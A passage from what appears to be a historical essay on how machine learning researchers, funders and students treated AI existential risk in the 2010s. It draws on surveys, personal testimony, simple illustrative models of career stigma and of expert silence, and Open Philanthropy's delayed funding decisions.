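Field suggested that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The data allow this but do not go far towards proving it:

- The link was weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks overstated was −0.23, so differences in one account for only about 5 per cent of the differences in the other (0.23² ≈ 0.05).
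- About a tenth of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them recruited through a fellowship that Field also attended. They knew the terms and were worried, which would produce some correlation even if nobody else's knowledge made any difference.
- People who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, so concern may lead to familiarity.
- Field had respondents read a short passage, in some cases Russell's own, and their opinions barely changed.

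Field's survey also shows how little a general expression of concern can mean. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 42 per cent agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, so at least 19 per cent must have agreed with both.

### Did researchers misjudge their colleagues?

A researcher deciding whether to bring up AI risk at work had to judge colleagues' views mostly from what people said in public. This can produce pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view but keep quiet because they wrongly think few others share it. Their silence then helps convince others that the view is rare. If half of a department wants more safety research but everyone has only read Ng's remark about Mars, each person in that half may conclude that they are alone.

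*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language, about both their own views and their colleagues'. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements and estimated, in bands of 20 percentage points, what share of their colleagues would agree. Averaging the midpoints of the chosen bands gives a predicted share, and a large gap between it and the actual share shows that the field misjudges itself. An ordinary opinion survey cannot detect this, because it asks people only what they think themselves. Researchers were eligible if they had recently published at least two papers at the field's main conferences, and 327 of about 6,300 replied, or 5 per cent.

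The clearest case of pluralistic ignorance was about learning from other disciplines. Eighty-two per cent agreed that their field should make more use of insights from subjects such as linguistics and cognitive science, but respondents predicted, on average, that only 53 per cent would agree. The largest gap was an overestimate. Respondents expected 47 per cent to think that scaling up existing methods would solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17 per cent did. Michael and colleagues suggested that loud or prominent voices can mislead a community about what its members believe, and that young researchers may avoid a topic they think important because they expect reviewers not to value it.

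By the middle of 2022, language researchers largely knew that their colleagues were divided about AGI. Fifty-eight per cent of respondents agreed that understanding AGI, with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for their field, and respondents predicted a similar split among their colleagues. Thirty-six per cent thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war".

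Probably nothing comparable exists for the 2010s. Müller and Bostrom, Etzioni and the 2016 team all reported researchers' own beliefs, not what researchers thought their colleagues believed. The 2016 answers do show that a student would have been wrong to think most researchers considered AI risk nonsense, since only 11 per cent said the problem was not real, but right to think most considered it a poor thing to work on. Nobody measured which of these students believed. Better information about colleagues' opinions would have reassured a student who held the first belief, but not one who held the second.

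### Hostile, indifferent or concerned

The 2016 survey is the best guide to what the field believed in the 2010s. About a tenth of those who replied denied that the problem was real or wanted less safety research. Around two-fifths were content with the small amount of safety research then under way, and nearly half wanted more. But fewer than one in ten thought Russell's problem was more valuable to work on than other problems in AI. Most of the field therefore agreed with the public sceptics that the work could wait, but only a small minority agreed that the danger was a fantasy.

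A researcher can consistently call a problem important and decline to work on it, because the choice also depends on their chance of making progress. Suppose a researcher thinks solving Russell's problem would be worth ten times as much as solving their current one, but gives themselves a 1 per cent chance of useful progress on it, against 20 per cent on the current one. The expected value is 0.1 for Russell's problem (10 × 0.01) and 0.2 for the current one (1 × 0.20), so they keep working on the current one. In 2023, 57 per cent of respondents thought Russell's problem was harder than other problems in AI. In 2016, researchers also had few established methods for studying it, so it was reasonable for them to rate their own chances as low.

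A respondent could also say that "society" should prioritise safety research without giving anything up, because the time and money would be other people's. Taking up the work themselves meant leaving a subject in which they already had skills, collaborators and a reputation.

Alexander compared the respondents to people who agree that the poor need food more than they themselves need luxuries, but who keep buying luxuries because giving the money away would be a lot of work and "make me look really weird". He was guessing about their motives, since the questions on Russell's argument covered how important, valuable and difficult the problem was, but not what a researcher would expect to lose by working on it.

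## What a researcher risked by taking up the subject

Alexander's guess that researchers avoided AI safety partly because they feared looking weird is hard to test. People who were in the field, most of them speaking years later, describe mockery, polite avoidance and colleagues who kept their worries to themselves. But there appears to be no documented case from the 2010s of a machine learning researcher who lost a job, a grant or a publication for taking AI risk seriously.

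### How a machine learning career was made

An academic career in ML began with a place on a doctoral programme, and the best programmes rejected almost everyone. Dan Hendrycks and his co-author Thomas Woodside put the admission rate for Berkeley's AI programme at 1 or 2 per cent. Hendrycks took his doctorate at Berkeley and now directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Professors chose among applicants on letters, early research and a statement of research interests. With so many strong candidates, an applicant who wrote about human extinction could lose a place just by making one professor hesitate.

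A student in the 2010s depended heavily on one adviser, who suggested problems, paid for computing and travel, and was usually a co-author of the papers. An adviser who thought AI risk was silly could deter a student from working on it just by showing no interest, because a student working alone would produce less than students whose advisers helped them.

Researchers built their reputations by publishing at a few annual conferences, where anonymous reviewers decided which papers to accept. The conference then called NIPS (now NeurIPS) accepted only about 400 papers in 2015 and drew almost 4,000 people, according to Krakovna (2015), in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*. Reviewers liked methods that beat earlier ones on a shared data set, and a paper about controlling machines that did not yet exist had no such result. A reviewer might reject it because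 the research seemed weak or because the subject seemed absurd, and the author would often not know which.

Chance also played a large part in which papers were accepted. In 2014 the organisers of NIPS had two separate committees review the same tenth of the submissions. One committee rejected 57 per cent of the papers that the other accepted, compared with the 77.5 per cent expected if both had chosen at random.

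When the student applied for jobs, the adviser and a few other senior researchers wrote confidential letters, in which faint praise could do as much harm as criticism. Most members of a hiring committee worked in other areas, so they relied on those letters and on the list of conference papers. A new professor in the United States had about six years to win grants from panels of other researchers and to persuade outside experts to support them for tenure, a permanent post. Someone who disapproved of the subject could hurt the candidate's chances at any of these stages, and the candidate would rarely find out.

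Companies hired on much the same record. Their researchers did not need tenure, but they needed a manager's support for a project and often the company's permission to publish, so a great deal depended on who ran the laboratory. DeepMind's founders took AI risk seriously from the start, while Andrew Ng, the chief scientist at Baidu, dismissed it.

### David Krueger's account

The fullest account of raising AI risk inside a deep learning group comes from David Krueger, now a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal. Until late 2012 he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away. Then he took Hinton's online course on neural networks and cut his estimate to a couple of decades. He joined Bengio's group in Montreal as a master's student in 2013, already worried about extinction. He expected that the experts had good reasons to be calm, that they were looking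 forward to AI replacing humanity, or that they had not really thought about it. He met a few who welcomed the prospect, but most had not thought about it.

Krueger kept quiet at first because he did not know how people would react. The first conversation he remembers was over drinks, when a labmate asked the table what would happen after superhuman AI. He answered that it would probably "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. He tried to explain that such a system might find other uses for the planet's matter, but he thinks they still considered him nuts. He says he does not remember the details well.

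Bostrom's book turned these occasional exchanges into a long argument. Bengio, one of Krueger's supervisors, went on Radio-Canada to play down the fears in the press. He sent the interview to the group's mailing list with an article criticising the January 2015 letter, although his own name is on it. Krueger replied to the whole list that he agreed more with "the alarmists", though not entirely. He thought the letter's research priorities document conveyed too little urgency, probably to win wider support, and he called for "a radical refocusing of research". The thread ran to 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

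Part of this account does not rely on memory, because Krueger has published his first email. Bengio also brought up whales' brains in *Popular Science* at the time, which fits Krueger's memory of him doing so in person. Other members of the group wrote 34 of the 66 replies. This suggests that people in Montreal could discuss the subject, although many of them may have been telling Krueger he was wrong.

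Krueger now recalls that in those years virtually everyone he talked to mocked him openly, called him crazy or accused him of fear-mongering. But in his 2015 email he told the group that the study of such risks was "rapidly evolving into a reputable scientific field, and rightfully so". He had reason to make his side sound respectable because he was trying to win an argument, but he evidently thought his colleagues might believe him.

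From about 2016 people became more polite. When strangers at conferences asked Krueger what he worked on, he would say he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone. They would say this was cool, and that they worked on computer vision. If he asked whether they worried about AI killing everyone, they said not really, and that they mostly thought about their own research. He felt they were treating him like a member of a cult and wanted to change the subject without being rude.

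Krueger later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that for most of his time in the field the risk of extinction had been "a taboo topic", and that researchers "feared for their careers if they talked about it". He said this had set back public discussion by years. He did not name anyone who had suffered for speaking, and said he had talked about the risk himself at every opportunity for over a decade. His testimony is easier to reconcile with the polite strangers if the taboo covered talk of extinction but not safety research in general.

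In the 2023 article *Facing AI extinction*, Krueger attributed researchers' dismissal of the risk mainly to culture and history. After several waves of hype had come to nothing, he wrote, most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded. When outsiders raised the question, researchers called it science fiction, often without knowing the arguments.

Bengio's memory of the period is similar but less dramatic. In an interview with Garrison Lovely, *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, recorded in late 2023, he said that Krueger had been very concerned but that he himself "didn't really pay too much attention". He had thought the danger was too distant for anyone to do much about, and that AI would bring many benefits first. With a laugh, he guessed that about 0.1 per cent of the field used to pay attention to the question and that the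 figure had risen to perhaps 5 per cent.

Bengio had the most power over Krueger's early career and disagreed with him in front of the whole group, but there is no sign that Krueger suffered for the argument. He stayed in Montreal for his doctorate under Bengio's colleague Aaron Courville and has since become a professor there.

### Other people's testimony

Bengio has said that others were more cautious than Krueger. He told University Affairs, in *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’* (2024), that researchers' attitudes had changed radically since the public warnings of 2023, and that before then many people had been worried but "didn't speak up for fear of being judged". He had already discussed "taboos among AI researchers" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘AI Godfather’ Yoshua Bengio* (2023). Bengio led one of the world's main deep learning groups and had himself dismissed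 the danger, so he had no old grievance. But he did not say who the worried researchers were or how he knew what they thought, and "judged" could mean anything from mild disapproval to losing a job.

In the same interview, Bengio recalled that for a long time only "a few nuts like me" had urged caution about computers. His memory may have shifted, since a year earlier he had written in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that for most of his career he did not think about harmful uses of his research at all.

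That essay also gives a reason for silence unrelated to punishment. Bengio read Stuart Russell's book on the control of AI before it came out in 2019 and understood the argument, but went on feeling good about his own work and "looking the other way". He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. He also found it painful to consider that the work he had built his identity around might be destructive, and he suspected that other researchers dismissed the thought for the same reason. It is hard to tell from outside whether people avoid a subject because it is painful or because they are afraid of their colleagues.

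In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at Harvard, compared the attitude of academics to the suspicion people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". This is very close to Krueger's sense that strangers thought he was in a cult, but described from the viewpoint of the suspicious academics. Her comparison suggests that people objected to feeling that someone was trying to convert them, as well as to the idea itself.

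By the early 2020s Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in Tübingen and now head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, had discussed AI safety with between 100 and 200 academics in chats, talks and poster sessions. Most of them were doctoral students, and most were more open to the subject than he had expected. They took him less seriously when he began with extinction, and were more interested when he began with a technical problem, such as how hard it is to see why a neural network does what it does. Professors and postdoctoral researchers were the quickest to dismiss the subject, though he had spoken to only a handful of them.

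The doctoral students told Hobbhahn that they might not be able to publish safety work and that other academics might not take them seriously. He found that they often cared most about finding a way to combine safety with an academic career. Even people who agreed that the problem was very serious rarely changed what they did. But some wanted to describe their existing research as safety work without changing it much, which suggests that the label was not purely a liability.

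Hendrycks and Woodside gave a harsher picture of ML at about the same time. They called "safety" and "value alignment" "toxic" words in the field and said that people often derided talk of superintelligence as science fiction, though they added that safety was becoming more respectable through its links with established topics such as reliability. A reader asked how this fitted with the 2016 survey, in which most respondents thought Russell's problem at least moderately important. The reply was that the description came mainly from Hendrycks's own experience since about 2016, and that surveys do not always show how people feel about a research area or the researchers in it. That is reasonable, since someone can rate a problem as important and still look down on a colleague who works on it, but it also means that the claim is one well-placed person's impression.

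All of this evidence is testimony, and the reports by Hobbhahn, Hendrycks and Woodside describe the early 2020s better than the years around 2013. Hobbhahn thought the subject had become much easier to discuss in the previous three years, so his findings may understate how hard it was earlier.

### Mockery, lost opportunities and silence

There is good evidence of mockery. Krueger and Shane Legg both remember it, and Ng and Etzioni joked about the subject in print. Mockery is unpleasant and a warning to others, but a researcher can endure a lot of it without losing a job.

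Krueger, Bengio, Hobbhahn and Hendrycks all describe fear, suspicion or derision, but none of them identifies anyone who missed a job, a grant or a publication because of concern about AI risk. Such losses would matter more than these reactions, but the evidence for them is much weaker. The claim that concern about AI risk damaged careers in the 2010s therefore rests on what people expected, and nobody has shown how often they were right.

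The lack of documented cases is not strong evidence that nothing happened. Letters and committee discussions are confidential, and a rejected candidate who blames prejudice looks like a bad loser. The randomness of conference reviewing would also hide a real penalty. Suppose reviewers accepted 22.5 per cent of ordinary papers, the rate implied by the 2014 experiment, but only 15 per cent of equally good papers on AI risk. A student who submitted eight papers would expect 1.2 acceptances instead of 1.8. No student could detect a difference that small in their own record. Detecting it would take comparing hundreds of papers of similar quality, and nobody seems to have done that.

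There were also few people to penalise. Krueger believes he was only the second person to enter AI largely because of the risk of extinction. If ten researchers had spoken openly in those years, each with a 10 per cent chance of serious career damage, the chance that all ten escaped it would still have been 35 per cent (0.9 to the power of 10).

Researchers' decisions to stay silent leave even less trace, because a paper that was never written can't be rejected. One documented case is *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which argued that safety should be a leading research priority and set out four problems for the field, including how to steer ML systems. The abstract based this argument on the systems' growing size and abilities and on their use in high-stakes settings. Hendrycks and Woodside later explained that the paper was for academics, many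 of whom "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk", and they discussed many of the same problems again, this time giving that risk as the reason to work on them.

This is better evidence than a general recollection of being afraid, because an author was explaining a particular choice soon after making it. It also shows that researchers could work on safety without mentioning extinction, as Hendrycks and his co-authors did when they published a list of safety problems and urged others to solve them. But a student who read only the paper would not have learned that one of its authors was worried about human extinction, and might have kept thinking that hardly anyone in the field was.

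### A model of the choice

Fear can keep people out of a subject even if penalties are rare. Let *V* be the extra value a researcher expects from working on safety instead of their present subject, after allowing for the chance of making no progress. Let *p* be the chance of a serious penalty and *C* its size. The researcher should take up safety if

*V* > *p* × *C*

The numbers below are invented, on a scale where 100 is the value a person places on their entire future research career.

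| | Chance of a penalty (*p*) | Size of the penalty (*C*) | Expected penalty (*p* × *C*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student | 20% | 80 | 16 |
| Tenured professor | 30% | 10 | 3 |
| Industry researcher | 10% | 40 | 4 |

Students had the most to lose because a bad start can end an academic career. Early success brings better collaborators, students and funding, which bring more success, and early setbacks compound in the same way. Professors were more visible and so more likely to attract disapproval, but tenure limited their losses to invitations, some grants and perhaps some good students. Industry researchers might have lost a project or a promotion, but companies were competing for people who understood deep learning, so they would not have had trouble finding another job.

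If safety work is worth 8 to each of them, the professor and the industry researcher should take it up and the student should not. The model predicts that tenured professors would be the first to take it up. Some did, including Russell and Andrew Davison, the professor of robot vision. But most professors did not, and of the people Hobbhahn met, the senior ones were the most dismissive.

The most likely explanation is that most professors put *V* below even their small expected penalty. Bengio had tenure and a worldwide reputation, and he says he left the problem alone because it seemed remote. If safety work was worth 1 to him on this scale, an expected penalty of 3 would have outweighed it. Even with no penalty, he would have had little reason to take it up, since a gain that small would not justify the effort of learning a new subject. Stigma can explain a worried student's behaviour much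 better than an unworried professor's. It may still have affected professors indirectly, by making them less likely to read the arguments that could have raised their estimate of *V*.

The decision depends on the penalty a person expects, and that expectation may be wrong. If the student's real chance of a penalty is 5 per cent, the expected penalty is only 4, and the student ought to take up safety. But a student who has read Ng's joke about Mars and heard labmates laugh may put the chance at 20 per cent and stay away. If everyone does the same, nobody finds out that the danger was smaller than it looked. Pluralistic ignorance could have kept people out of the field in this way even if nobody was ever refused a job.

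Researchers could also lower the risk by not saying why they chose the subject. A student who studied how programs infer what people want, and never mentioned extinction, might cut the chance of a penalty from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, which would be low enough to make the work worth doing. On these figures, stigma discourages people from explaining why they work on safety more than it discourages the work itself.

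Speaking up was less worthwhile for a researcher than doing the research, because most of the benefit went to other people. A student who told the lab that they were worried might make it easier for the next person to say so, but would gain little personally. If the student gains 0.5 from speaking up and would lose 10 from a small drop in standing, a 10 per cent chance of that drop is enough to keep them quiet, because the expected loss is 1.

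The model leaves out some things that matter. A student has only one career and may fear a small chance of ruining it more than the expected value would justify. A neglected subject can also bring rewards, because a newcomer has less competition and may become known quickly. *V* also differs between people. Krueger thought everyone's survival was at stake, so his *V* was enormous, and he argued with his supervisor in front of the whole group while still a master's student.

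### The people who prospered

Several people who took up safety early did well. Viktoriya Krakovna co-founded the Future of Life Institute while she was a doctoral student at Harvard. In December 2015 she helped organise a symposium at NIPS on the effects of machine learning on society, whose speakers included LeCun, Ng and Legg. She went on to work on safety at DeepMind.

Ng was less hostile there than his reputation would suggest. He changed his comparison from overpopulation on Mars to overpopulation on Alpha Centauri, but he also endorsed long-term safety research. According to Krakovna, he said that it was not his cup of tea but that someone should be working on it, so a student in the room would have heard the field's best-known sceptic support the work. Ng also argued that nobody can predict anything more than five years ahead. Murray Shanahan, one of the organisers, replied that nobody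 could then rule out human-level AI within twenty years either. Legg said that the risks were less imminent than the media implied but deserved more research, and he suggested topics such as how to interrupt a system safely.

Two years later, Krakovna reported in *Deep Safety* (2018) that long-term safety was "slowly going mainstream" at the same conference, and that its organisers had chosen several papers on the subject for talks. One of the papers she described, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, was about how a system can work out what a person wants from an imperfect statement of it. Hadfield-Menell is now a professor at MIT. Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as a doctoral student, became a professor at Berkeley. Krueger was a founding research director of the British government's AI safety institute, as he mentions in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part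 one*.

These careers show that a researcher could take up AI safety in the 2010s and still have a future in machine learning. They are much weaker evidence about the average risk, because people who did badly, or never dared to start, are hard to find a decade later. Suppose 100 students were worried about AI risk in 2013. Seventy said nothing and worked on something else, 20 tried safety and gave it up after a bad reception, and 10 persisted and succeeded. Someone who now asked well-known safety researchers how their careers went would hear ten success stories, and would hear the same sort of stories if all 100 had tried and succeeded. Alexander's 2015 list of concerned researchers has this problem because he limited it to people who were already eminent.

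Selection affects the stories of hardship too, because they come mostly from people who stayed and did well, and who may enjoy remembering themselves as outsiders. A student who raised the subject, met with mild interest and then went into computer vision would have no reason to write about it. A fair test would have followed everyone who was worried in 2013, whatever they did next, and compared them with equally able students who weren't worried, but nobody ran one.

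Many of those who prospered also had protection. Hadfield-Menell's advisers included Russell, and Krueger's supervisor tolerated being contradicted. Krakovna joined a company whose founders shared her concern, and according to Transformer, such companies in the early 2010s could offer people interested in safety more resources, time and prestige than universities could. Demand for deep learning skills was growing so fast that a researcher who met disapproval in one place could often find work elsewhere. The risk may have been much larger for a student whose adviser despised the subject and who had nobody else at the university to turn to. The successful careers don't show what happened to people in that position.

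Students have rushed into AI safety since then, but it is hard to tell how much of this is due to the stigma fading. Saphra calls the subject "super, super hot" in computer science departments, and applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Students now have less to fear from taking it up, but AI has also become far more capable and safety jobs far more plentiful, so they would have more reason to apply even if there had never been a stigma.

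## How funders read experts' silence as disagreement

Stigma could also affect people who had no machine learning career to lose. Donors and students who cannot judge a technical argument usually look at what experts think of it. If the experts say nothing, an outsider may conclude that they have examined the argument for AI risk and found it wrong, even when they are quiet for another reason, such as fear of looking foolish.

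The best-documented example is Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell in 2007 and later led Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell and became a major funder of work on AI risk. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (Open Philanthropy, 2016), he described how he had misread experts' lack of interest for years. Interviews and blog posts from those years support much of his account.

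### What Karnofsky concluded, 2007 to 2012

Karnofsky first heard about AI risk in 2007, from people who later joined effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In 2010 he wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. But he did not think donors should give to the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called.

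He felt unqualified to judge the Institute's ideas himself. It mattered most to him that hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed them. He assumed that a topic so important must have experts, and that they had strong counterarguments but were not bothering to reply. He was also influenced by the many people who found the ideas "wacky" or "silly", because he thought an idea with so little acceptance was probably unpopular for a reason.

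Karnofsky (2011) was already reasoning this way when he interviewed the Institute's staff in February 2011. He told them that he knew too little about AI to rely on his intuitions, but that the famous people who ought to know better "mostly seem to ignore your arguments". The staff replied that Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, had spent several days searching the San Francisco Bay Area for a good rebuttal, had found none and had become a donor.

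That May, Karnofsky phoned Tallinn. According to their edited transcript, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Tallinn said the AI developers he had talked to "aren't necessarily aware of these issues". He thought many experts had not heard of the problem, while Karnofsky believed they had an answer to it. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call and sided with Karnofsky. Amodei thought the Institute's idea of "friendly AI" was so vague that it might not apply to whatever people eventually built.

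Karnofsky then guessed that the experts' unspoken argument concerned the difference between an agent, which acts on its conclusions, and a tool, which only reports them, as a map program shows a route without driving the car. When he published this objection in 2012, he again cited the Institute's lack of impressive endorsements. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, admitted in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012) that it had not tried very hard to get any. He also pointed out that a textbook co-written by Stuart Russell devoted three and a half pages to AI risk.

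That reply should have weakened Karnofsky's inference. Few experts had endorsed the Institute, but this was poor evidence of what they thought about the danger. A researcher could take the danger seriously without having heard of the Institute or wanting to be associated with it. Russell, at least, had already written about the danger.

### What changed his mind

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in AI. From what they told him, their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the Institute's topics, or "reluctant to talk about them for fear of appearing unserious to others", and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the danger. His account directly links researchers' fear for their reputations to a funder's decisions, but it is second-hand, and he mentioned the fear only in a parenthesis, after the lack of interest.

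In January 2014 his team began to investigate and asked some experts what they thought. Tom Mitchell, who chaired the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, did have objections. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014*, he thought AI risk was probably not a significant concern for the next 20 to 40 years, and that researchers had little incentive to build a dangerous system. But he could imagine a threat arising by accident in the very long run, and thought the question deserved at least a little attention.

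Thomas Dietterich doubted that machines would improve themselves explosively. GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* records his example of an assistant program from the 2000s that could run for only about a week before it filled its disks. This described existing systems fairly, but people can add storage. He also saw little economic incentive to build general AI, which companies' later spending has contradicted. Like Mitchell, he wanted more work on safety.

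In GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014*, Russell gave several reasons why his colleagues paid so little attention to AI risk, and stigma was only part of the explanation. Some thought the subject unserious because it came from science fiction and from people on the fringe of AI with weak technical credentials. Others took any talk of danger as an attack on their field by people who feared technology. Most were busy with nearer-term problems. Russell thought the main obstacle was that nobody had a technical framework for studying the risk. He had run a workshop called "The Big Picture" in the late 1990s and came away thinking that most of the field was not interested in AI's long-term effects.

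By June the team was divided. In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, Berger (2014) wrote that he was inclined to defer to most experts, who seemed unconcerned. But he had not seen credible AI researchers support that view with a rigorous public assessment, and he thought it might be worth funding one. Karnofsky added a note asking whether the inactivity reflected "justified confidence that action is not needed now" or whether people were failing to act when work might well help. He guessed the second, and thought the stakes justified some work even if it had a fairly low chance of making a difference.

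*Superintelligence* changed Karnofsky's mind more than anything else. He had skimmed it before publication and thought its message was much like MIRI's but clearer, so he expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it got a lot of favourable attention, and Russell agreed there was a real problem. Friends told Karnofsky that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. He did not find the published criticisms compelling, and he saw no AI researcher use the tool argument he had attributed to them.

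Two representatives of his team then attended the January 2015 conference. What he heard about it convinced him that experts had no strong hidden counterarguments, though he did not read the open letter that followed as an endorsement of Bostrom. He concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise. Machine learning researchers knew how to build AI systems, but most had not had the time or inclination to think about the long-term danger.

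### How much silence proves

Bayes' rule is a formula for how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. Here the belief is that experts have good objections to the argument about AI risk, and the evidence is their silence:

odds of good objections after silence = odds before × P(silence if they have good objections) ÷ P(silence if they have none)

The first probability is high, because refuting a fringe claim takes time and brings little credit. The second depends on why experts without a good objection might stay quiet. Let *u* be the chance that they have not looked at the argument, and *f* the chance that fear keeps them quiet if they have. If they speak up whenever they have looked and are not afraid, then

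P(silence if they have none) = *u* + (1 − *u*) × *f*

The table uses invented numbers and treats the field as a single expert. The funder initially puts the chance that experts have good objections at 50 per cent, and assumes that experts who have them would stay silent 90 per cent of the time.

| Situation | *u* | *f* | Chance of silence if experts have no good objections | Chance that they have good objections, given silence |
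|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts have probably looked and are not afraid | 10% | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| Experts have probably looked but may be afraid | 10% | 50% | 55% | 62% |
| Experts have probably not looked and are not afraid | 70% | 0% | 70% | 56% |
| Experts have probably not looked and may be afraid | 70% | 50% | 85% | 51% |

Karnofsky's view in 2012 was close to the first row, where silence is strong evidence. If the last row is right, the same silence should raise the funder's estimate only from 50 to 51 per cent.

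Even without stigma, experts' silence can be poor evidence of disagreement if they haven't thought about the question, as the third row shows. Lack of attention was probably a larger factor than stigma in practice, since even in 2022 most of the researchers Vael Gates interviewed had not considered AI's long-term future. Fear made silence even less informative, and it may have been one reason researchers did not look into the question.

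The error grows if a funder treats each expert's silence as independent evidence. Using the figures in the last row, a funder who does this with 20 silent researchers will raise their estimate of the chance that good objections exist from 50 to 76 per cent. But if all 20 are silent for the same reason, such as never having read the argument, the last 19 add almost no evidence.

Asking experts for their objections is a much better test. Suppose experts who have good objections give a convincing answer 80 per cent of the time when asked, and experts who have none do so 10 per cent of the time. If the funder hears nothing convincing, the chance that good objections exist falls from 51 to 19 per cent. Tallinn's tour of the Bay Area and GiveWell's interviews were informal versions of this test.

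Someone still has to decide what counts as convincing. In 2011 Karnofsky thought he was unqualified to judge, but by 2015 he was rejecting AI researchers' objections. By then he had learned more about machine learning, including why agents might be easier to build than he had assumed. He had also grown closer to effective altruists, and one of his housemates had worked at Bostrom's institute. He considered this a minor influence, but people can't easily tell how much their friends have changed their judgement.

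### The case for deferring to experts

Most startling claims that experts ignore, such as designs for perpetual motion machines, are wrong, and a funder has no time to investigate them all. Suppose experience suggests that experts have good objections to 95 per cent of such claims. Silence of the kind in the table's last row leaves the probability of a good objection at about 95 per cent, and a round of interviews that turns up no convincing objection lowers it only to 82 per cent. The funder can reasonably remain sceptical because similar claims have a poor record, but the silence adds hardly any further reason for doubt. Whether an 18 per cent chance that experts have no good objection justifies a grant depends on how much is at stake.

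Karnofsky also had his own reasons to doubt MIRI. He thought it was poorly run, and its staff seemed to think they might build human-level AI themselves, well before anyone else. He remembered that most of the supporters he met agreed with much of this criticism but argued that the goal was so important that even an infinitesimal chance of success made MIRI the best charity. MIRI itself did not make this argument. Karnofsky might have refused to fund MIRI even if a dozen famous professors had called the danger real in 2011.

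In 2016 he asked himself whether he had been slow to change his mind because he did not want to be associated with "low-status people", and wrote that it did not feel that way. Introspection is weak evidence of this, but in 2010 he had publicly called the risks enormous and announced that he would attend the Singularity Summit. Someone worried mainly about embarrassment would probably have done neither.

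### Whether other donors and students reasoned alike

There is little evidence about people other than Karnofsky. Those who told Scott Alexander to come back with more credible believers used much the same rule as he did. David Krueger had also thought that the experts might have good reasons to be calm. He learned otherwise by joining Bengio's group, but a student who made the same guess and chose another subject would not have found out.

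Small donors reacted differently to Karnofsky's 2012 critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. One commenter reasoned that an organisation that had neglected basic management might also be neglecting the basics when it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. A donor who posted *I was wondering—what fraction of people here agree with Holden's advice* preferred a malaria charity that GiveWell recommended because its results were more certain, not because of what experts thought. People who relied on GiveWell's recommendations could have been affected by experts' silence without considering it themselves.

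Jeff Kaufman, who was trying to assess the risk for himself, asked an expert directly. He explained in *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017) that he chose Amodei, by then at OpenAI, as a machine learning researcher worried about AI risk. Talking to Amodei was a good way to hear the strongest argument for concern, but it was unlikely to reveal whether other researchers had answers to it.

### How long the misreading delayed funding

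Karnofsky's deference probably did little harm before 2011. GiveWell recommended only charities with proven results at the time. The Singularity Institute was spending about $500,000 a year, and it told him in February 2011 that it had no immediate plans for more funding.

The delay mattered more after September 2011, when GiveWell announced GiveWell Labs, which could support more speculative work and later became Open Philanthropy. Its investigation of AI risk began 28 months later. In March 2015 it listed AI risk among its priorities, behind biosecurity (Open Philanthropy, 2015). The first large grant, $1,186,000 towards the Future of Life Institute's research programme, followed in August 2015 (Good Ventures, *Future of Life Institute*, 2015).

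If Karnofsky had discounted the silence in September 2011, and the investigation had taken the same 19 months, that grant could have come in April 2013. Deference therefore delayed the grant by at most about 28 months before the investigation began, plus the time spent during it on finding out what experts thought. Deference probably accounts for less, perhaps a year or two, because GiveWell Labs had many other causes to examine and Karnofsky's doubts about MIRI left him with few obvious organisations to fund.

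Even a year or two could have mattered to such a small field. Open Philanthropy had given about $7.5 million by September 2016, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, several times the recent annual budgets of MIRI and Bostrom's institute combined. Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected* put its total at over $110 million by March 2019, although half of that went to a new policy centre at Georgetown University.

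It is less clear who could have used the money in 2013. Dietterich told GiveWell that funding agencies were less interested in safety than in making AI more capable, and that grants would probably attract academics to the subject. If he was right, funders who waited for experts to show interest were withholding grants that would have helped to interest them. According to GiveWell, the Future of Life Institute received about 300 proposals requesting nearly $100 million in total when it invited applications in 2015. That suggests many researchers would have responded to an earlier offer, though fewer might have applied before *Superintelligence* and the January 2015 letter.

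## How safety work became acceptable to machine learning researchers

Machine learning researchers accepted safety research several years before they accepted talk of extinction. From about 2015, a small group of researchers, most of them trained in ML, restated parts of the argument about AI risk as problems their colleagues could test on existing systems. Open ridicule of the worry about extinction faded later, mainly after language models improved and Hinton and Bengio changed their minds in 2023.

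### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

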